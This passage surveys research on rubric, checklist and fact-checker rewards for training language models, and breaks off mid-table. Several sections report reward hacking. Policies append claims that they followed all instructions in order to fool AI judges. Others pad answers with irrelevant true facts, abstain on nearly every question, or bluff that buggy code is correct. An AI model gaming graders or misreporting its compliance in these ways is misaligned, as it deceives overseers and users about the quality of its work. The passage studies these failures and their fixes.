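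Reward models can make the opposite mistake. Skywork, a highly ranked reward model, scored one sentence containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and a similar one at 8.0, though both were acceptable. With a checklist, the judge gave both about 97.

### Checklists written from failed answers

These examples come from a method called Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, which replaces the single grade with yes-or-no questions written for one prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had four models of different sizes answer each prompt, then asked the 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to list the ways an answer could fail. They did this because a checklist written directly from a prompt can merely repeat it. Each possible failure became a question with a weight from 0 to 100. For the login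 function, weak answers might run to 60 lines or leave out the explanation, and each failure would suggest a question.

Every checklist also included the same item for checking that the answer addressed the request directly and in a fitting tone, and this item had the maximum weight. In early experiments without it, models sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

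The checklists then produced training data as follows:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The 72-billion-parameter judge grades each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the grades are averaged. If it returns 80 fifteen times and 40 ten times, the average is 64.
3. Where a program can check an item exactly, a model writes one. The program returns 0 or 100, and the item's final grade is the average of that number and the judge's grade.
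4. The answer's score is the average of its item grades, weighted by importance.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, label the higher-scoring answer as better, and train the policy with DPO.

Programs check these requirements because language models are bad at counting. Models read text in tokens, which often span several characters, so they struggle to tell whether a letter appears at least three times. A program can count the letter in one line of code, and it can check the 40-line limit on the login function with `len(code.splitlines()) <= 40`.

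Such a program is an external check, but a model decides when to use one and writes the code, and the model can make mistakes at either step. In the translation example, the program gave the jumbled answer a score of 100, and only the judge's grade distinguished the two answers.

### What checklists improved

The main test of countable limits is IFEval, a 2023 set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Its two measures are the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and each has a strict and a loose version. Loose scoring also checks the answer with its first line, last line or bold and italic markings removed, so a model doesn't fail just because it opened with a pleasantry.

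Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same policy in several ways, always with the same 72-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The table gives the average of the four IFEval scores. In InFoBench, a judge checks answers against a list of questions, and in Arena-Hard, a judge compares answers to ordinary user requests with those of an older version of GPT-4.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard |
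|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 32.6 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback-style ratings | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO, one grade for the whole answer | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| DPO, checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 |

The whole-answer judge used nearly the same prompt as the checklist judge and also averaged 25 grades, but training on its labels made the policy slightly worse on all three tests. Checklist training was the only method that improved the policy on all five tests in the study.

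The IFEval gain is small and appears almost entirely under loose scoring. The share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 75.0% to 77.3% under loose scoring, but only from 72.5% to 72.6% under strict scoring. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that IFEval results varied moderately between training runs. The six-point gain on InFoBench is more convincing, although InFoBench grades answers with questions much like those used in training.

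Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate the teacher worked surprisingly badly. Sharma and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model worked as well as learning from its preferences, but they started from models without earlier instruction training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already had a lot. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the version without instruction training, imitating answers from WildChat beat checklist training by 55.8% to 51.7% on FollowBench, another instruction-following test.

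The checklist's two kinds of grading seem to work better together than alone, at least for the model that already followed instructions. On FollowBench, that model satisfied every constraint in 71.4% of cases before training, 73.6% after training on program checks alone, 73.8% with the judge alone and 75.3% with both. Oddly, adding programs to the judge improved results on content constraints from 55.2% to 66.4% but worsened them on format constraints from 68.7% to 64.0%, although programs are best at checking format. Adding programs also worsened results when training started from the other version of the model, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

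Results also depended on how the checklist was written. When the teacher extracted questions directly from the prompt, the trained policy did slightly worse on IFEval than the untrained one and scored 72.8% instead of 75.3% on FollowBench.

Checklist scores predicted which answer people preferred less accurately than specialised reward models did. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, they matched people's preferences 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Skywork reward model. Yet training on Skywork's scores lowered the share of IFEval prompts fully followed under strict scoring from 72.5% to 68.0%. Lee and colleagues had earlier seen a similar mismatch between accuracy at predicting preferences and results after training.

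Grading the answers took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs, while training the policy took about three hours. Averaging five grades per item instead of 25 cut grading time to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistently on FollowBench.

### When an average hides a failure

A weighted average lets a strong result on one item make up for failure on another. Suppose that the checklist for the login function has these three items, leaving aside the one that every checklist shares:

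| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Python function log users in correctly? | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Is the code at most 40 lines long? | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Do two sentences explain how the site stores passwords? | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Answer A scores

$$\frac{100 \times 90 + 60 \times 100 + 40 \times 0}{200} = 75$$

and answer B scores 72, so A wins although it leaves out the explanation altogether. The filter would probably keep this pair because the answers differ by 80 points on the third item. Training would then steer the policy away from the only answer that included an explanation.

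B's grade for length shows another weakness. It could be the average of 100 from a program that counted the lines correctly and 40 from a judge that guessed. If only the program had graded that item, B would have scored 81 and won.

An item on SQL injection or on the truth of the explanation would appear only if the model writing the checklist thought of it.

### AdvancedIF: full marks or nothing

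*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test built at Meta on the principle that a user who sets six conditions usually wants all six met. Human experts wrote its 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. Some prompts combine at least six instructions in one message. Others depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, or on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. In one prompt, the user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining.

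An answer succeeds only if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rates it as meeting every criterion. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, which made the test hard. GPT-5 had the best result in the original comparison, at 77.9%.

He and colleagues used the same rule as a training reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ meets every criterion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

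Under this reward, answer A from the login example gets nothing. Answer B gets the full reward if the judge passes it on every item.

Experts could not write rubrics for all the training prompts, so a version of the Llama 4 Maverick model learned to write them from several thousand expert examples. Another copy of Llama 4 learned to judge responses against the rubrics. It was first trained to imitate human verdicts and their written justifications, then trained by reinforcement learning, with the share of criteria on which it agreed with the experts as its reward. Its agreement with people, measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. Training the judge took about 19,000 prompts, so this AI feedback still depends on a good deal of human judgement.

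A third copy of Llama 4 was the policy, and online reinforcement learning raised its score on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain on system prompts. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. Its score on IFEval, which He and colleagues regard as saturated, rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%.

A policy trained with a reward equal to the share of criteria met scored 53.6%. This favours the stricter rule, but the test, like that rule, counts only complete successes. The results were also inconsistent across types of prompt. Partial credit did better than the strict rule on multi-turn conversations, by 64.4% to 56.4%, but on single complex requests it did worse than no training, by 49.8% to 60.7%.

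He et al. suggest that partial credit may let more of the judge's mistakes into the reward. But the strict rule, which rewards an answer only if it passes every criterion, is also sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong verdict can remove the whole reward. If a judge correctly passes a satisfied criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a prompt with eight criteria earns its reward only 43% of the time. The strict rule can also leave GRPO with no better answer to reinforce, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and all of them may fail.

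### Answers that praise themselves

Early in this work, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into passing them. He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The answer had to be free of oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it had to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end.

In one comparison, a user asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes. The policy trained without them followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised one joke and wrote out the whole set again, twice.

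Training the judge also seemed to help. A user wanted a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. With the original Llama 4 as its judge, the policy learned to write an invitation, count the exclamation points in public and rewrite the text over and over. With the trained judge, it simply wrote the invitation. (It used more than five exclamation points, though.)

He et al. report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they published individual examples instead of rates. The criteria also cover only tricks the researchers had already noticed. Later work measured how rubric exploitation grows as training continues.

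### Where the criteria come from

Rubrics spread to other subjects at about the same time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them for online reinforcement learning in medicine and science. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, which a smaller model used to grade the policy's answers. Compared with using grades from 1 to 10 without a rubric, this method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

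A further experiment suggests where the medical gain came from. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench prompts kept out of training.

| How the judge graded the training answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
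| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without that answer, and combining the two worked best. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, was much less useful than criteria written for each question.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of using a rubric. The judge either checked each criterion separately, with a weighted sum as the reward, or read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10. The single grade produced slightly better policies overall. So part of the benefit of a rubric may come from telling the judge what to look for, even if it doesn't grade each item separately.

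Viswanathan and colleagues found it best to write criteria from the failures of sample answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that this can miss requirements that all the samples satisfy or all violate. If every sample login function pastes the username directly into the database query, comparing them won't reveal the injection vulnerability. Their system, ReVeR, derives criteria by reasoning about the request alone, and sorts them into hard rules, which an answer must satisfy, and principles, which it can satisfy to a degree.

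To test this, Liu and Wang compared rubrics with ones experts had written for the same requests. For instruction following, ReVeR's criteria matched the experts' with an F1 score of 46.3%, compared with 34.9% for the better of two systems that had learned from contrasts between good and bad answers. Neither system used Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist method, which asks for possible failures instead of differences between two answers, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

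Liu and Wang then trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric gave the human-preferred answer a higher score. It became slightly better at predicting preferences on average, but its agreement with the expert rubrics fell from 46.3% to 38.1%. It dropped many explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general criteria about qualities such as accuracy. The writer gets no reward for a strict yes-or-no rule when both answers pass or both fail, whereas a graded principle can usually separate them. Training a rubric writer to predict preferences can therefore bring back some of the vagueness that rubrics were meant to remove.

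### How well judges grade a single criterion

Breaking a request into criteria helps only if the judge can grade them. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can do so on 3,486 cases, each with a request, an answer and one criterion. They began with more than 20,000 criteria and had four strong judges grade all the criteria for an answer at once. They discarded every criterion on which the judges agreed, then had the same judges grade each remaining one separately. They labelled a case "easy" if the judges now agreed. If not, two reasoning models reviewed the judges' arguments, and the case was labelled "hard" if those two models agreed.

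The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer met and its accuracy on criteria the answer did not meet. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
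| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |

These figures understate how often judges are right in ordinary use, because the test leaves out every criterion on which the four judges agreed from the start. The labels also came from AI models, and people agreed with them in 85% of a sample of 160 cases, so a score in the eighties on the hard cases may be about as high as the test can measure. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%, but it had helped set the labels. GPT-4o, which many researchers have used as a judge, did only a little better than guessing on the hard cases.

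Judges did better when they graded one criterion at a time. On a sample of cases, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole list in one call. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict added about seven points in both setups. The comparison is somewhat biased towards separate calls, because the labels for the easy cases came from judges that graded one criterion per call. The result is still relevant to AdvancedIF, whose judge grades the whole rubric in a single call.

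The choice of judge can also change a model's apparent quality. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from one model. When the judges checked the whole list in one call without written reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. With separate calls and written reasoning, the scores ranged only from 62% to 74%. GPT-4o was especially weak at judging order, with 61.3% accuracy on criteria such as whether items appear in the required sequence. In a closer analysis, all four judges had trouble telling whether an answer kept up an assigned role, which even people may disagree about.

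*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether students' chemistry exam answers met individual criteria. The model agreed with human grades 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller, older language model trained specifically for this task had reached 86.8%. These criteria concern chemistry rather than instructions, but comparing with human grades gives an idea of a judge's accuracy without relying on another AI judge.

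### Small judges and what they fail to write

Separate calls take a lot of compute, because online training may grade millions of criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get verdicts with less compute from models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They took the numbers that represent a model's internal state after it has read the question, the answer and one criterion, instead of having it write "yes" or "no". They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from those numbers.

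On science questions, the written verdicts of a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.443 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" verdicts), while the probe scored 0.835. On general requests with explicit constraints, which are closer to instruction following, the probe raised weighted accuracy from 0.518 to 0.875. The gap almost disappeared with the largest model, whose written verdicts reached 0.888.

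So a small model may process enough information to recognise that an answer fails a criterion but still write the wrong verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found something similar when their model's estimates identified better summaries more reliably than its critiques did. The probe uses more of this information but returns only a number, with no explanation for a person to check.

Xie and colleagues then used the probe as a reward for a policy that answered science questions. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from written verdicts by a model almost five times as large. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the written verdicts. A probe on the larger model was more accurate on fixed answers but produced a policy that scored only 0.506, because the probe gave so many answers nearly full marks that the training algorithm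 had few differences in score to learn from.

GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probe and also graded the final policies, so the results partly measure how well a policy learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. In a blind comparison, people preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, which confirms that it improved. The comparison did not include the policy trained on the larger model's written verdicts. The probe was less reliable on answers from unfamiliar models, where its macro-F1 score fell to 0.741.

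### Judges that run code

ReVeR's judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, can run programs, so it does not have to guess at counts. It identifies the criteria that a program can check, writes the program and uses the result to reach its verdict. It judges the remaining criteria by reading the answer. ReVeR combines the verdicts so that an answer that satisfies more hard rules always scores higher. Principles only separate answers that satisfy the same number of hard rules.

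In one example, a user asked for advice on choosing a college and wanted the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times. One answer contained it 16 times and the other 13 times. ReVeR counted the letter with a program and chose the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge twice as large that only reads the answers, had the same criterion but chose the wrong answer in all six.

Liu and Wang also tested judges on pairs of answers to IFEval's prompts. ReVeR picked the right answer 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the version. TIR-Judge, which also runs code, scored 83% with a larger model, and Rubric-ARM scored 71%. The model underlying ReVeR also scored 71% when it had the tools but no training in judging, so access to Python was not enough by itself.

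The researchers then used different judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same policy Viswanathan and colleagues used. Rubric-RM is another judge that evaluates responses only by reading them.

| Judge and training method | IFEval prompts fully followed, strict | Answers claiming compliance, out of 541 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.1% | 1 | 52.9 |
| ReVeR, DPO | 77.1% | 2 | 54.2 |
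| ReVeR, GRPO | 76.0% | 2 | 52.5 |
| Rubric-RM, GRPO | 75.0% | 1 | 56.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 63.4% | 56 | 62.0 |

Online reinforcement learning with Rubric-ARM as the judge produced a policy that, like Meta's, often ended its answers by saying that it had followed the instructions. It followed fewer instructions than before training, but its Arena-Hard score rose by nine points, most of which disappeared after a correction for style. Its IFEval score was 12 points higher under loose scoring, which can ignore an answer's first or last line, so in many cases the text that the policy added around its answer broke the instructions.

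ReVeR's policies did not pick up the habit of claiming compliance, probably partly because such a claim cannot change the number that a program returns. But ReVeR also writes criteria differently from Rubric-ARM and grades each answer separately instead of comparing two. Rubric-RM has no tools either, yet its policy rarely praised itself. In another test, that policy broke 34% of the capitalisation rules, compared with 4% before training.

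## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning against automatic fact-checkers

By 2025, reasoning models had given developers a new reason to check answers during training, as online reinforcement learning does, instead of beforehand, as FLAME did. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and had learned mostly from rewards for correct maths and code. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two of them on six sets of questions that need long factual answers. The share of claims supported by web sources was 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way, and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B than for Qwen 2.5 32B.

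### Paying for each supported claim

In August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues released an online method for long answers. They had VeriScore check all of an answer's claims at once instead of one after another, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds (with 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone). Their policy was the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated the most accurate of its own reasoned answers to 3,000 questions, then answered about 4,000 more for this reward:

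$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $S$ is the number of those claims that web searches support. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers at the same precision, even without the detail term. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 18/21, or 0.857, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 45/51, or 0.882, though both have a precision of 90%. An answer with a single safe fact scores only 0.5, so a model can no longer get a high score by writing almost nothing, as it could when rewarded for precision alone.

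The model can instead raise its score by padding its answers. Suppose that 7 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, for a score of 0.636. Adding ten true statements about a related subject raises the score to 17/21, or 0.810. The researchers usually set $\mu$ to 0.1, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses the whole relevance bonus. They saw this behaviour in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

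They trained the policy with different combinations of terms. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
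| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision filled its answers with general statements, and GPT-4o preferred them least often as a result. The relevance term largely fixed this, despite its small weight. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore chose the version with the precision and relevance terms, but not the detail term, as their main model. DPO with the same fact-checker reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

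No people checked these results. The researchers trained with their fast VeriScore and evaluated with the original, so the policy had not just adapted to one judge model. But both versions count a true, irrelevant statement as a success, and GPT-4o's preferences are the only evidence of how much of the gain came from padding.

### Paying only when nothing is contradicted

An all-or-nothing reward removes the profit from padding. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed one that October:

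$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before training, up to ten web pages are collected for each prompt. A search program then selects the eight most relevant passages, and a judge model with 32 billion parameters checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. Because the judge doesn't split the answer into claims, training runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

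If the evidence contradicts the remaining claims, the answers with 18 of 20 and 45 of 50 supported claims both get 0, and adding more correct facts would not change that. Longer answers are therefore riskier. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-claim answer earns the reward 36% of the time, a 10-claim answer 60%, and a one-claim answer 95%. The policy would get 0 for the two sentences about password storage in the login answer, since any page on hashing contradicts the second. It could get 1 by deleting that sentence, even though the user had asked for two.

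The reward is also 1 for "I don't know" and for an answer with an invented detail that no stored page mentions. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty too low, the trained model wrote very short answers.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B. The first column shows the percentage of wrong claims in long answers, and the second shows the percentage of wrong answers to short questions. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's answers to everyday requests with a reference model's answers.

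| Training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO, ranked by VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Online, AI judge's overall grade | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Training on an overall grade that an AI judge gave without evidence made the long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's grade by only 0.1 out of 10.

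With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know" 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was right as often as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

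The advantage over VeriScore on AlpacaEval may be overstated. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as only checking claims, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that answers get worse without a reward term for relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general tests, and used the same tests to show that the policy had kept its skills. The VeriScore policy lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the stopping rule may not have limited both policies' losses equally.

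Their other experiments suggest that the binary form itself matters. When the same judge graded factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy again wrote true but less relevant statements.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Short questions with known answers allow a simpler reward. A common choice pays for a correct answer and treats everything else as a failure, so a guess with a 1% chance of success is still worth more than admitting ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, a method they first released in September 2025, use three levels:

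$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if } y \text{ admits not knowing} \\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The middle level matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both score −1, the update favours neither, but if "I don't know" scores 0, the update favours it. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining when $p$ is above one half.

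Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. A larger Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer. For the last row, a rule-based program made this comparison during training instead.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correct or not | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three levels | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
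| Three levels, rule-based program | about 0% | 3.6% | about 96% |

The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half and raised the number of right ones, but the gain in right answers depended on the web pages. Without them, wrong answers across four sets of questions fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers slipped from 32.1% to 31.0%. The policy had learned little besides when to abstain. On questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the policy with the two-level reward gave wrong answers nearly every time.

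Raising the reward for abstaining made the policy abstain more often. At a reward of −0.5, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ was above 25%, and the policy abstained on 15.4% of questions. At +0.5, the threshold was 75%, and the policy abstained on 33.7%.

The collapse with the rule-based program shows that a program is not always a better grader than a model. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the program's inability to handle nuance. The program probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so that more than half of the model's answers were marked wrong and abstaining earned more reward. The AI judge did well here, but it was given the correct answers. Somebody had to supply them, so the method does not extend to questions that nobody can settle.

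### When bluffing pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out in general when a reward of this kind teaches a model to take the safe payment. Suppose that one response always pays $b$, and an honest attempt pays $r$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. In a group of $n$ answers, $k$ of which take the safe option, the expected advantages over the group's average are

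$$A_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

The update therefore favours attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1. To apply this to abstention, take a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for an error. Adding $\lambda$ to all three leaves the differences unchanged and gives $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. Answering then survives if

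$$\lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With TruthRL's penalty of 1, this is the same threshold of one half. (Wei and colleagues used the standard form of GRPO, which also divides by the spread of the rewards and can shift the threshold.)

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the abstention case with a small Qwen model that got 70% of school maths problems right when it answered, so the threshold was a penalty of about 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3. When the penalty was about 9, it learned to say it didn't know the answer to nearly every problem, including those it could solve.

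It survived slightly beyond the threshold because training also improves the model. As attempts succeed more often, $p$ rises and may pass the break-even point before the attempts die out. To separate this effect from the size of the reward, the researchers used a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold on logic problems, five of the runs with a real checker ended honest and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

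In their other experiments, a model reviews a program and either calls it correct, which tests can't prove, or calls it buggy and supplies an input that makes it fail. The safe response is to bluff by calling the program correct. For the login function, the bluff would be "this function is secure", and the username `alice' --` would be an input that makes it fail. The researchers deliberately rewarded every "correct" verdict, whether it was true or not. When $pr/b$ was 0.95, two code models learned to call nearly all buggy programs correct.

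Increasing the reward for found bugs fixed this, but only up to a point. With the ratio at 2, both models called sound programs correct about as often as before training. At 3, they called sound programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%. Training on either kind of program affects verdicts on the other because an update that makes "buggy" more likely on one program also makes it more likely on the rest.

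The internal states of the bluffing models still distinguished true cases from false ones, even though their answers no longer showed the difference. On the logic problems, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state before training. In the models that had collapsed, the same classifier still ranked a true case above a false one at least 92% of the time.

All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and each task had an exact checker. With open factual questions, the checker makes mistakes too, and if it often rejects correct answers, $p$ falls just as it does when the model doesn't know the answer.

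### Choosing what to keep before answering

"I don't know" is a crude response to a request for a long answer, most of which the model may know. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, instead teach a model to rate each step of its reasoning and build the answer from the reliable steps. They call this calibration-aware generation, and they make the training data as follows:

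1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web searches. The step gets the label "reliable" if enough of its claims have support, and "unreliable" otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
4. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer in one go.

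After training, the model produces the labels itself, without searching. In a sample of 1,000 training answers, the rewriting raised the factuality score from 68% to 80%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original material.

Luo and colleagues measured results with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with whether an answer contains enough correct claims. They also trained the same models with the two online rewards for long answers.

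| Model | No training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

A further stage, in which a larger trained model corrects a smaller one, raised the two smaller Qwen models to 66.1 and 70.6. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by at most 13%. The labels seem to control what goes into the answer, since answers grew longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the reverse.

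VeriScore supplied the labels and also measured the results. GPT-5 rewrote the answers and was also the model inside VeriScore during the evaluation. People did not check the factual gains. The middle columns are mainly useful as a second test of the online rewards, which raised the scores by more than six points for Llama but barely changed them for the two smaller Qwen models. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large reductions in errors for those same Qwen models. If correct claims stay level while wrong ones fall, F1 should rise, so the two papers are hard to reconcile. Researchers often tune a competing method less carefully than their own, which may explain the difference.

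### An independent reproduction of five methods

Each of these papers used its own models, questions and judges, which makes the published gains hard to compare. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested five such methods under the same conditions. Besides FLAME and the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, they chose three others:

- **FactAlign** learns from whole answers and single sentences that a fact-checker has marked as acceptable or not.
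- **KnowRL** uses online training on short questions, with 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt and trains with PPO.

The binary reward and TruthRL were not among the five.

The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setting but could not fully reproduce any of their results. FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher than those from ordinary training, while Lin and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.6 points. On general instructions, an AI judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, but a version the researchers retrained without the original's general-purpose data got worse.

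KnowRL's released model reproduced its published result, but the improvement is misleading. Its score on 500 short factual questions, which counts only the questions it attempts, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Meanwhile, its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward encourages refusal. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $3p - 1$ on average and refusing earns 1, so refusing earns more unless $p$ is above two thirds. Four of the researchers' own training runs ended with at least 97% refusals. A fifth, which used a lower learning rate and a preliminary stage of imitation, avoided this.

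Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also used. VeriScore graded biographies and answers to factual instructions, and GPT-4o graded short answers. The third column leaves out supported claims that don't address the request, and the last column gives the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA |
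|---|---|---|---|---|
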